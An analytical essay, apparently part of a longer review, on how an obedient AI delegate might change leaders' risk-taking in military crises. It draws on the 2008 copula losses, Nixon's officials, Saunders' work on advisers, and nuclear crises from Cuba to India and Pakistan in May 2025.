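Banks and rating agencies used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely borrowers were to default together. It gives each borrower a hidden score from a bell curve, and a borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold. The more closely the scores are correlated, the more often borrowers default together. Suppose two loans each have a 5 per cent chance of default, and a slice loses money only if both default. If the loans are independent, the chance of this is 0.25 per cent. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3,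 it is about 0.7 per cent. If the loans always default together, it is 5 per cent.

In 2001 the rating agency Standard & Poor's chose a correlation of 0.3 for mortgage securities of the same type, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. Its records of defaults on risky subprime mortgages came from a period when house prices rose almost continuously. When house prices fell, these securities failed together. Citigroup lost $34 billion on pools of them, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

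Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, gave the popular explanation, that people largely ignored warnings about the formula because it was making them so much money. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, investigated what its users had thought by interviewing 29 "quants", the analysts who build financial models. Eight of the interviews took place before the crisis, so hindsight could not have influenced them. In five of them, the quant gave an opinion of the formula. Four were critical, including three who had helped to develop models of this kind, and even the fifth said it underestimated extreme events. Five people are a very small sample, and modelling specialists may have been more sceptical than the executives above them.

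The quants kept using the formula because their banks were organised around it. A trader who signed a ten-year deal wanted the expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. Accountants allowed this only if the profit looked reasonably certain, which they judged with the market's standard model. Risk controllers used the same model to check whether a trader had hedged a deal's risks, so a trader using a better model could have looked reckless. JPMorgan's analysts had developed the version that became standard, but the bank did not use it to value its own deals until a year later, when everyone else was using it.

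People's accounts of what they believed also conflict. In May 2005, Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford, and several hedge funds lost large sums on trades whose gains and losses were supposed to offset each other. One banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models almost infallible. But in January 2007 one interviewee told MacKenzie that nobody was stupid enough to think such a trade was safe if conditions changed, though he may have been speaking with hindsight.

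The losses large enough to destroy banks came from the mortgage pools, not from the departments where most of these quants worked. Investors and banks often left the rating agencies to analyse these pools. Many investment managers could buy only securities with good ratings, so a good rating gave them permission to buy. Two interviewees described using software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a pool top ratings. They could exploit the agencies' models without believing them. But a senior figure at one firm that managed such pools stared blankly when MacKenzie asked which correlation model it used, because the firm had none of its own.

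The size of the losses suggests that some leaders of these institutions underestimated the danger. A bonus can explain why a trader would make a bad bet, but not why the owners would want him to. Some people in an organisation can therefore have bad incentives while others have false beliefs. In a government, an admiral who wanted a confrontation might choose the delegate's assumptions, and a prime minister who knew nothing about them might believe the result.

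### Permission without belief

A low estimate could also let a leader take a risk that rules would otherwise forbid. Take the bolder prime minister from the frigate example, who would have sent the ships even on her staff's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of war. Suppose her cabinet forbids any mission with an official estimate above 2 per cent. She could not send the ships on her staff's estimate, but she can on her delegate's estimate of 1 per cent. She may privately, and correctly, put the danger at 4 per cent. In that case she is not overconfident, but relying on the delegate has still raised the risk of war from almost nothing to 4 per cent.

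Correcting her beliefs would do nothing in this case. The cabinet would need an estimate from someone who did not want the mission, or a limit on how far the delegate could lower the official figure. Bank regulators chose such a limit in Basel III, the successor to Basel II, which includes a floor that limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. If the cabinet never accepted a figure below half of the staff's estimate, the official risk would be 2.5 per cent and the ships would stay in port. But they would also stay there if the delegate really had cut the danger to 1 per cent.

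A leader's precautions might show what she believes, much as the German banks' interest rates suggested what the banks knew about their borrowers. A prime minister who tells her cabinet that a mission is safe while quietly evacuating her embassy in the other country's capital probably does not believe her delegate's risk estimate.

Other features of banking have no good equivalent in a crisis. Behn and colleagues had 237,985 loan records from the approved portfolios, enough to reveal a gap between 1.76 and 2.59 per cent. The prime minister has only a dozen incidents, too few to tell a 1 per cent risk of war from a 4 per cent one. She also has no market price to show that her delegate's estimate is out of date, as option prices could have shown the banks.

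Capital rules also turn a lower risk estimate into a definite amount of extra lending. Few governments have a similar rule for how many more ships to send when the estimated chance of war falls, so a leader may take on less extra risk than a bank would. But she may find it harder to reverse course. A bank can reduce its leverage by selling assets, though perhaps at a poor price if other banks are selling too. A prime minister who withdraws her frigates after her delegate raises its estimate of the chance of war may lose the disputed waters and encourage her neighbour to push further.

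Using a model can also make it less accurate. MacKenzie and Spears argue that the low correlations that the agencies assumed made it profitable to bundle mortgage securities with little regard for their quality, which helped to cause the joint defaults that the models had rated as unlikely. Unlike the mortgage borrowers, the prime minister's neighbour may want to defeat the model she relies on, her AI delegate. If he learns that it treats fishing boats as harmless, he can put soldiers on them, and its record with real fishing boats will no longer indicate the danger.

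## Historical studies of advisers who restrain or embolden leaders

A cabinet can restrain a prime minister by setting a formal limit on risk, but her staff can also restrain her without any rule, by objecting, delaying, refusing, resigning or leaking to a newspaper. An AI delegate that does what she wants might do none of these things.

A leader whose staff quietly drop some of her orders can face a lower risk of war than one whose delegate carries out every order, even if the delegate handles each mission better. In the frigate example, a bolder leader who would have sailed anyway cut her risk of war from 5 per cent to 4 by switching to the delegate. But if her staff had been dropping three in ten of her orders, her risk with them was only 3.5 per cent per order, and the switch raised it. The switch raises the risk whenever staff drop more than one order in five. Nobody knows the real proportion,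 because officials who stall successfully rarely write it down. The best-known American examples come from Richard Nixon's presidency.

### Nixon's officials

In 1969 Nixon ordered a nuclear alert. He sometimes embraced the "madman theory", the idea that a president gains by letting the world think he is willing to use a nuclear weapon. According to a press account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016), his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, made excuses about exercises and readiness, hoping Nixon would forget the order. Nixon persisted, and the alert went ahead. Sagan reports that during the operation a B-52 bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons came dangerously close to an accident.

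Other officials resisted openly. In September 1970, the White House was considering whether Israel should use ground troops against Syrian forces in Jordan. Secretary of State William Rogers urged Nixon to wait for more information, according to a diary entry in the Nixon Library's *September 21, 1970*. In October 1973, Elliot Richardson, by then attorney general, resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. His resignation alerted the public but did not prevent the firing, which another official carried out the same night.

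The most famous case dates from the summer of 1974, as Watergate was ending Nixon's presidency. According to an account quoted on Marginal Revolution, Nixon was drinking heavily, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to divert emergency orders, especially any involving nuclear weapons, to himself or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Schlesinger's own version is narrower. In the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, part of the Pentagon's official history, he recalls instructing that any White House order that bypassed him should be brought to him and that nobody should act on it. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons or Kissinger in the quoted passage.

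There is fairly good evidence that Schlesinger gave some such instruction, but poor evidence of what it covered. TIME describes a front-page *New York Times* story about it from 25 August 1974, about two weeks after Nixon left office. The new president, Gerald Ford, discovered that the press reports came from remarks Schlesinger himself had made at a lunch with journalists. The early reports and the interview Schlesinger gave Pentagon historians in 1991 therefore rest largely on his own account of his conduct. For this episode the official history cites that interview, Ford's memoir and another Pentagon history, but no written order. The OSD Historical Office nevertheless credits Schlesinger with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders, though the instruction is not known to have stopped any order.

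Ford called Schlesinger's action "inexcusable". In 1975 he came to think that Schlesinger had deliberately ignored his orders too, during the fall of Saigon and a few weeks later, after the hijacking of the American ship *Mayaguez*. Ford was not facing impeachment, and nobody thought him unstable. An official willing to ignore a dangerous president may also ignore a sound one, which is a serious problem in a country where voters choose the president and not the defense secretary.

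Leaders also learn from their advisers' resistance and try to prevent more of it. Laird had insisted on choosing his own people at the Pentagon. When Richardson asked for the same right in 1972, Nixon resisted because he didn't want another defense secretary as independent as Laird. An obedient AI delegate is close to the kind of subordinate Nixon wanted.

A leader may also depend, without realising it, on staff who don't act on her angriest orders. If she is used to this, she may go on giving such orders to a delegate that carries them out within a minute. A delegate that understood her well enough would know which orders she didn't mean, but a faithful delegate may not understand her that well.

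### How experienced advisers can add to the danger

*No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) studies the gap between how risky an option is and how well leaders assess and reduce that risk. Saunders argues that experienced advisers can widen this gap if their leader knows little about foreign policy. The overconfidence she describes is mainly the advisers' own. In the earlier model, the difference between q and b represents misjudgment of the risk.

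An inexperienced leader is bad at checking her advisers' work, because she does not know which questions to ask. Her advisers know this, so they have less reason to criticise their own plans before she sees them. She also gives them more power than she may intend. If a policy is simple, one briefing can make her almost as expert as they are, and she can take the decision back, but war is too complicated for that. Saunders cites research in which feeling powerful made people take more risk, and a model in which overconfident chief executives invest too little in information because they trust their first impressions too much.

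Leaders with little experience also hear less disagreement. Such a leader may sideline a famous dissenter who makes her look like a novice, and her advisers are more likely to present plans that look precise and certain.

Saunders compares the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq because many of the same people advised both presidents. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. In October 1990 he asked for a briefing on an option to attack Iraqi forces. Before that briefing, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, questioned the plan at length. Cheney concluded that attacking with the forces then in place would be very risky, and Bush reached a similar view the next day. He later ended the war without trying to remove Saddam Hussein.

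His son George W. Bush had almost no foreign policy experience. On 5 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, he asked General Tommy Franks about plans for after the war. Franks replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns, and there was little follow-up. Cheney, now vice president, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had great freedom. Powell, now secretary of state and the best-known sceptic, had little influence beyond persuading Bush to involve the United Nations. Saunders thinks that a more thorough look at the risks of invading with a small force might have prevented the war.

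Comparing two wars cannot settle the matter. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them, and the younger Bush disliked nation building before he appointed anyone. Saunders accepts that hawkish preferences are hard to separate from the overconfidence that can come with experience. The way the younger Bush changed gives her argument some support. By 2007, when he decided to send more troops to Iraq, he was questioning his advisers much more and was willing to overrule them. But he had also watched the war go badly for four years, which would make most people ask more questions.

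Almost any leader would be a novice at judging an AI delegate. Saunders notes broad agreement among researchers that expertise in one field transfers poorly to another. The elder Bush could find the flaws in a war plan but might not have known what to ask about a model's training data. A delegate that puts the chance of war at exactly 1 per cent also offers the kind of precision Saunders expects to appeal to inexperienced leaders.

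A delegate could also help such a leader by suggesting questions she would not think to ask, such as who will run the cities once the army arrives. These questions would help her check her generals, but not the delegate itself.

### Groups and flatterers

Consulting a group may not make a leader more cautious. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments on biases that researchers have linked to hawkish choices. They include thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it, assuming that an adversary meant to cause harm, and gambling to avoid a loss. Carly Wayne, who worked on the experiments, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to make hawkish decisions. Discussion can also push a group further in the direction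 it already leaned, which Saunders links partly to a shortage of opposing arguments.

If that is right, a leader who replaced a committee with a delegate might make decisions nearly as good. But the experiments are about what groups decide, and Laird mattered because of what he did after Nixon had decided. Even when a group shares its leader's biases in a meeting, one member may still lose his nerve when the order arrives.

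Human staff also flatter leaders, as AI systems can. History News Network describes a tendency for presidential aides to become "yes men" who are afraid to tell hard truths. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, summarise the theory of groupthink, which holds that close-knit advisers prefer uniformity to dissent and so overestimate the odds of success.

Yet the younger Bush's advisers fought constantly, and Saunders observes that his father's circle was friendlier. Arguments among advisers restrain a leader only if someone raises the risk that matters, and many arguments are about who has authority over what. In June 1974, Schlesinger told his subordinates to accept no guidance from Kissinger's State Department on any subject. An AI delegate that replaced that kind of dispute would be an improvement.

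### Unauthorised acts, parochial plans and misread orders

Staff who can refuse orders can also act without authorization. In 1972 General John Lavelle lost his command because of bombing raids on North Vietnam that he seemed to have ordered on his own authority. A *Washington Post* journalist wrote at the time that he had taken a war into his own hands, with grave implications for a nuclear age. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Following the President's intent cost Gen. John Lavelle his job* reports that an Air Force review board ruled in 2009, and again in 2016, that Lavelle had acted within his authority. But the magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* reports that the Pentagon declined in November 1971 to give commanders more authority to bomb.

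A faithful delegate would not start a bombing campaign for its own reasons. It could record every order and ask immediately about any that was unclear. That might not have been enough in Lavelle's case, because the president's wishes seem to have conflicted with the Pentagon's written rules. A delegate in that position would have to know whose instructions came first, and one faithful to the president might break rules his own government had issued.

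Advisers also shape plans to suit their departments. Rumsfeld wanted a leaner military, and Saunders argues that because Rumsfeld controlled postwar planning, most of the search for information was limited to his goal of toppling Saddam Hussein with a small force. An AI delegate has no department whose interests it would favor, unless a department chose its data and goals.

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines how organisations that handle nuclear weapons come close to accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. Someone sped onto the runway in a car to stop them.

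Sagan argues that complex organisations whose parts react quickly to one another cannot rule out such accidents, and that their competing internal interests make it harder to learn from each one. An AI delegate monitoring every base might have noticed that the alarm in Wisconsin did not match the one in Duluth. But it would also add another complicated part to the system, and it could act before a person had time to intervene.

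### What a delegate would keep, lose or improve

The table compares human staff with a faithful AI delegate not designed to resist its leader. The entries are inferences from these cases, because no government has replaced its crisis staff with an AI system.

| What staff do | What an obedient delegate would lose | What it would keep or improve |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A public reputation that makes dissent costly to ignore | It could keep listing risks, and cover more of them |
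| Delay | Time for a leader to change her mind | Urgent orders would go out sooner |
| Leak or resign | A warning to voters and legislators | Secrets would be safer |
| Refuse | A person's judgement on the day | Elected leaders would face fewer private vetoes |
| Plan | Knowledge that officials never wrote down | Plans might serve departments less |
| Carry out orders | A sense of which orders the leader did not mean | Fewer unauthorised acts and better records |

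An ordinary leader with disorganised staff might gain more from the last two rows than she loses from the others. But a leader in Nixon's condition in 1974 would lose the most important protection, assuming Schlesinger's instruction would have worked.

### Building a delegate that dissents

Designers could restore some of the friction by making a delegate argue against every mission before it sends the order, wait twelve hours before any step the leader cannot reverse, or require a second minister's consent. The language models in Köbis and colleagues' experiments mostly stopped complying with requests to cheat once their instructions explicitly banned it, so a delegate's obedience may depend partly on its other instructions.

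An objection tells a leader less when the adviser is required to object. Suppose one in ten of the missions a prime minister considers is a serious mistake, and an admiral objects to half of the mistakes but only 2 per cent of the sound missions. When he objects, the chance that the mission is a mistake rises from 10 per cent to about 74 per cent. If an AI delegate objects to every mission because its designers required it to, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and the prime minister will soon stop reading the objections. The delegate's arguments might still be useful if they raised something she had missed. Saunders cites a study of corporate boards in which groups moved less towards extremes when the directors with minority views had more relevant experience. A delegate might need a record of being right when it disagreed for its objections to have a similar effect.

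A government could also lose the restraint that human advisers provide without dismissing any of them. Erskine and Miller worry about leaders who attribute agency to AI systems. Officials might do the same and keep quiet because they assume the AI delegate has already weighed their objections. Rogers, for example, might not have asked Nixon to wait for more information if an AI delegate had just said they had enough.

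Who controls a delegate's dissent matters as much as how that dissent is designed. George H. W. Bush listened to his military's concerns about when to stop the 1991 war, so he might have accepted a delegate that argued with him, but Nixon would probably have switched the arguments off. The leaders who most need such a delegate are the least likely to choose one, so a cabinet or legislature would have to control the setting. Even then, a twelve-hour pause before orders take effect could make a prime minister more willing to give dangerous orders at night, thinking she could cancel them in the morning.

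## Nuclear history and the belief that escalation can be controlled

A prime minister who gives a dangerous order at night because she thinks she can cancel it in the morning assumes that she will still be in control by then. Several leaders of nuclear powers seem to have assumed something similar. Their decisions may be evidence of whether leaders took nuclear risks because they thought they could stop in time, which bears on the second and third links of the argument. They are not evidence of whether leaders would trust an AI delegate, since none of these leaders had one.

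### Limited nuclear war on paper

As the Soviet Union caught up with American nuclear forces in the 1960s, the American threat to answer any attack with all-out nuclear war was becoming hard to believe, so American officials looked for a smaller threat. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, describes the "limited nuclear options" they developed. These were weapons and plans for using a few nuclear weapons, possibly before the enemy did, to end a war before it destroyed both countries.

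The strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from manoeuvring short of a crisis to nuclear exchanges that would destroy civilisation. About two dozen rungs lay beyond the first use of a nuclear weapon, including an explosion that killed nobody and small attacks on civilians. Kahn also introduced the term "escalation dominance". A state has it if it is so superior on many rungs that its rival always expects to lose by climbing higher.

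For this to work, both sides must agree on roughly where the rungs are and be able to stop on one. Fitzsimmons doubts that they can. The weaker side may care more about what is at stake, and leaders under stress may misread each other's limits. It is also unclear where a cyberattack on a power grid belongs on the ladder. He adds, without offering data, that the side that thinks it is dominant may be more likely to underestimate its adversary's resolve. This error is close to overconfidence in a delegate.

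He still wants the United States to keep some limited options, because a rival losing a conventional war might use a few nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, told Congress more bluntly in 2015 that anyone who thought they could control escalation by using nuclear weapons was playing with fire.

A plan for limited nuclear war is weak evidence that the planners expected to control one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 that embraced "protracted nuclear war", and two months later President Reagan called for the ability to sustain one. They may have believed that such a war could stay limited, or they may have wanted Moscow to think they believed it.

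### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 Weinberger took part in Proud Prophet, a secret wargame with several hundred players. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reconstructs the game from participants' accounts and a press report. Schelling had suggested the game and led its umpires. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, made the final American decisions through stand-ins so that the other players would not know they were involved.

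The Soviet team attacked West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When NATO's front began to collapse, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides moved on to larger weapons against ports and bridges, then to strategic weapons against military targets, which also damaged cities. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger finally ordered the massive strike that NATO doctrine prescribed as a last step. The game ended with half a billion simulated deaths.

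Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey then abandoned several ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons. They had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike. If Bracken is right, this is a rare case in which a test made leaders less confident that they could control a war.

However, the Pentagon blacked out so much of the report on the game before releasing it that the findings are missing. The main sources on what Weinberger learned are therefore Bracken and Phillip Karber, who was one of the game's creators and stood in for Weinberger. Nobody seems to have recorded Weinberger's beliefs before and after the game. Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so although the game could show Weinberger that his assumption was unsafe, it could not show what Moscow would have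 done.

Five months later, NATO rehearsed a similar sequence in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, which the National Security Archive (2016) published, a limited nuclear attack failed to stop the enemy and commanders went on to a larger one. So limited strikes were still part of NATO's procedures, but the people who wrote the scenario did not assume they would work.

One game is also a poor guide to how often escalation gets out of control. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) describes a more recent wargame of a US-China war. The organisers ran it 15 times, and three runs ended in general nuclear war. A defense secretary who played in only one of the other twelve might have become more confident that escalation can be controlled.

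### What Kennedy and Khrushchev thought they controlled

In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and quickly counter the Soviet Union's growing strategic inferiority. The United States had already put missiles in Turkey and Italy without much complaint from Moscow, so he expected President Kennedy to accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. He planned to keep the missiles secret until they were ready.

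Khrushchev's colleague Anastas Mikoyan told him that the Americans would easily find the launchers because Cuba's palm trees gave little cover. According to HistoryNet, Mikoyan repeated his warning over several days until Khrushchev said, "Let's not talk about it anymore." Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the brink*, report that Soviet officers later surveyed the sites from the air and found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. The officers told their superiors, but the news never reached Khrushchev. Freedman, a historian of strategy, notes that after the Americans discovered the first Soviet air defences in Cuba, Khrushchev added to the risk by sending short-range nuclear missiles too.

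Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba is good evidence of overconfidence, but he was mostly overconfident about his plan. He thought he could hide the missiles and that Kennedy would give way, not that he could keep a war small once it had started. He also feared losing Cuba, so he did not take the risk simply because he felt safe.

Kennedy did not feel safe either, and put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even", according to the Belfer Center's *Plokhy’s New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*. He chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), a study of his advisers, finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of the choices they favoured. This finding supports the idea that fear restrains leaders, but it comes from one small group in one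 crisis.

Kennedy knew the crisis was dangerous, but he misjudged where the danger lay. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 42,000. They also had tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. According to the National Security Archive, the presence of these weapons was revealed only in January 1992, when the Soviet general who had planned the operation described them at a conference in Havana. Kennedy's generals did not know about the weapons when they urged him to invade. Khrushchev had ordered his commanders not to use the weapons without Moscow's permission, but he probably had no physical means of stopping them.

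On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The US government had told the Soviet government what this signal meant, but the explanation apparently never reached the crew. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and failing equipment aboard the submarines, which carried nuclear torpedoes. It reads a 1997 account by Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on B-59, as confirming that the captain could have used a nuclear torpedo. Another crew member said the captain ordered the torpedo readied and others calmed him down. How close he came to firing it is still disputed.

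On the same day, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. Another U-2 lost its way on a flight to the North Pole and strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. Kennedy had not ordered the flight over Siberia.

The danger continued after Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that three days later the US Navy forced another submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

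An AI delegate might have helped Khrushchev by passing on the officers' survey of the palm trees. It could not have warned Kennedy about the torpedoes, because nobody on his side knew about them. It might even have hidden a danger by avoiding small incidents. Before the crisis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had halted some reconnaissance flights over Cuba to avoid such incidents, and flights of this kind eventually revealed the missiles.

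### How the crisis became a lesson in control

Early accounts by Kennedy's associates attributed the outcome of the crisis to his brilliant management, according to Morgan (2023) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Historians now give more weight to miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck. Part of the compromise was secret. Robert Kennedy's memoir revealed his offer to withdraw American missiles from Turkey only in 1969, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship*. For seven years, anyone studying the crisis could have concluded that firmness alone had worked.

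Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is dangerous, and that governments have failed to learn from their crises. He focuses on France, where he finds some of the sources of this overconfidence especially acute. He also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders and so deter them. If he is right, a leader who believes nuclear crises can be managed may not feel the fear that is supposed to restrain her.

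His evidence is about how people interpreted a crisis afterwards. To show that overconfident governments take more risks, a researcher would need to compare the later behavior of governments that drew different lessons from it. But he identifies a way that a false belief in control can outlast the leaders who experienced the crisis.

### Kargil and May 2025

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability–instability paradox in 1965, long before it appeared in Powell's model. He reasoned that two nuclear powers that are both sure neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight small conventional ones.

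The usual case study is India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May and attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. The fighting killed hundreds of soldiers on each side. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after President Clinton pressed him to.

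Later accounts suggest that the few Pakistani generals who planned the operation expected India to accept the loss, or other countries to stop the war before India could reverse it. Like Khrushchev, they were mainly overconfident about how the adversary would react. India's order to its pilots suggests caution rather than confidence that it could control escalation.

The political scientist Paul Kapur argues that Snyder's paradox does not explain Pakistan's conduct well. In his view, Pakistan could attack a stronger neighbour because small wars in South Asia might turn nuclear, and this danger discouraged India from using its full strength and gave other countries a reason to intervene.

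The two explanations lead to different predictions about an AI delegate. In Snyder's, a delegate that made nuclear war seem less likely would encourage both countries to fight small wars. In Kapur's, Pakistan relies on India's fear of nuclear war. If a delegate reduced that fear, India would be more willing to hit back hard. Pakistan might then decide not to attack, or it might attack and the war that followed might be much larger.

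The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan looks more like a case of leaders believing they could control escalation. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. It called the strikes "non-escalatory" and said it had avoided military targets. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and within three days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases with missiles and drones. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

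India had some reason to think it could keep the fighting limited. It had sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and neither raid led to a larger war. Each success could have made a bolder strike look safe. But the government also faced intense public anger after the killings, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi might have ordered the strikes even if he thought them very dangerous. The records that could settle this are not public.

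The ceasefire does not show that either government had control throughout. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan only protested. The same accident on 9 May 2025, during the fighting, would have looked like an attack.

### Four ways to overrate control

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, describes four biases that could cause leaders to make bad decisions about nuclear weapons. Her article reviews earlier research and has no new data, but it helps distinguish mistakes that look alike from outside.

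Overconfidence is harder to correct if a leader avoids people who doubt her. In 1980 President Carter held decisive meetings about rescuing American hostages in Iran when he knew his secretary of state, who opposed the mission, could not attend.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own plans to go faster, cost less and succeed more often than they do. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win his war in Ukraine in three days. Khrushchev's secret shipment and the Kargil operation are also examples. As one remedy, she suggests breaking a plan into its parts. If a plan needs five things to go right, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance, the plan has only a 59 per cent chance of working.

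A coherent story can also make people overrate their ability to predict, which psychologists call the illusion of validity. McDermott cites a study by Scott Plous in which people thought a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war in general. This is impossible, since the first is one kind of the second. Herman Kahn's escalation ladder might persuade people in the same way, because each rung leads naturally to the next. A delegate that wrote a fluent account of how the neighbour would back down could persuade the prime minister even if its forecasts were poor.

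Under the prominence effect, people who have to justify a choice give too much weight to the value that is easiest to defend, which in a crisis is usually national security. A leader can then accept enormous violence because she sees it as protecting her people. She can do this without underestimating the danger, so a better estimate of the risk might not restrain her. The prominence effect could explain a strike ordered after a massacre better than the belief that escalation can be controlled does.

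McDermott doesn't think handing such decisions to AI would help, because she expects it to repeat human errors at scale. She doesn't test this, and a system could share some human biases without sharing them all. She does think AI could be useful for rehearsing crises and for supporting checklists of questions that a leader must answer before authorising a nuclear launch. She thinks authoritarian leaders need such procedures most and are least likely to spend time on them. One weakness of her examples is that Putin's confidence looks like a bias because his plan failed, and an equally confident leader who won would probably not appear in the article.

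### The case that leaders did keep control

No crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war, and leaders may deserve much of the credit. In 1962, Kennedy did not retaliate when Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba, and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from the island. The lawyer Theodore Voorhees argues, in a book described in The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, that there was never much danger of nuclear war that year. Reiter's view of the Cold War crises is similar.

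Leaders have also limited escalation more recently. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) discusses the war in Ukraine, where the United States neither matched Putin's nuclear threats nor gave in to them, but warned that it would respond to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon with a severe conventional attack. Pauly and McDermott accept that this restraint seems to have brought some stability, but add that luck may have played a larger role than people like to admit.

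The historian Marc Trachtenberg made a deeper objection in an article from the winter of 1990–91. He argued that the idea that statesmen can lose control and stumble into a great war rests largely on one case, the crisis of July 1914, and has little basis even there. By his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of negotiation and let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control". Hymans notes that other scholars dispute this reading.

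If Trachtenberg is right, a leader who thinks she can control a crisis is not necessarily overconfident. But an AI delegate could make abdication much easier. Bethmann Hollweg had to decide to stop trying to control the crisis, while the prime minister could simply leave her delegate in charge overnight. Trachtenberg also thought that leaders are more careful when they expect history to hold them responsible, and that talk of impersonal forces gives them an excuse. Blaming a machine that misread a signal would be a better excuse, because it would be specific and partly true.

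### Why survival is weak evidence

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said that the two sides avoided war over Cuba because they "lucked out". Hatfield's *Luck in War* contrasts this with Donald Rumsfeld's claim that resolve and courage, not luck, won the Cold War. The peaceful outcome does little to settle the disagreement, because either luck or resolve could easily have produced it.

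Suppose someone thinks two views of the Cuban missile crisis are equally likely. One is that skilful leaders kept the risk of nuclear war down to 2 per cent. The other is that leaders had little control and the risk was one in three, the lower of Kennedy's figures. The chance of avoiding nuclear war was 98 per cent on the first view and 67 per cent on the second, so learning that it was avoided should raise this person's confidence in the leaders' skill only from 50 to about 60 per cent.

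Events during the crisis can matter more than its outcome. Suppose an incident like the one aboard B-59 had a one in ten chance of happening if the leaders had firm control, and a one in two chance if they did not. Learning about it should cut the same person's confidence in that control from 60 to about 23 per cent. These numbers are invented, and someone could object that Arkhipov's calm was a kind of skill. But it was not Kennedy's or Khrushchev's skill, and neither could have counted on it.

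In the same way, the prime minister would learn more from her delegate's dozen quiet incidents by finding out what happened in each one, and whether the delegate turned her ships away or a captain had begun turning before the order came.

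## War histories in which new technology raised leaders' confidence

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two governments misjudge which of them is stronger. According to the Hoover Institution's review of the book, such misjudgements stop governments from settling a crisis. If both sides expect to win, neither will accept the terms a weaker side would. A new weapon or system can easily cause such a disagreement about strength, because neither side has seen how well it works in a war.

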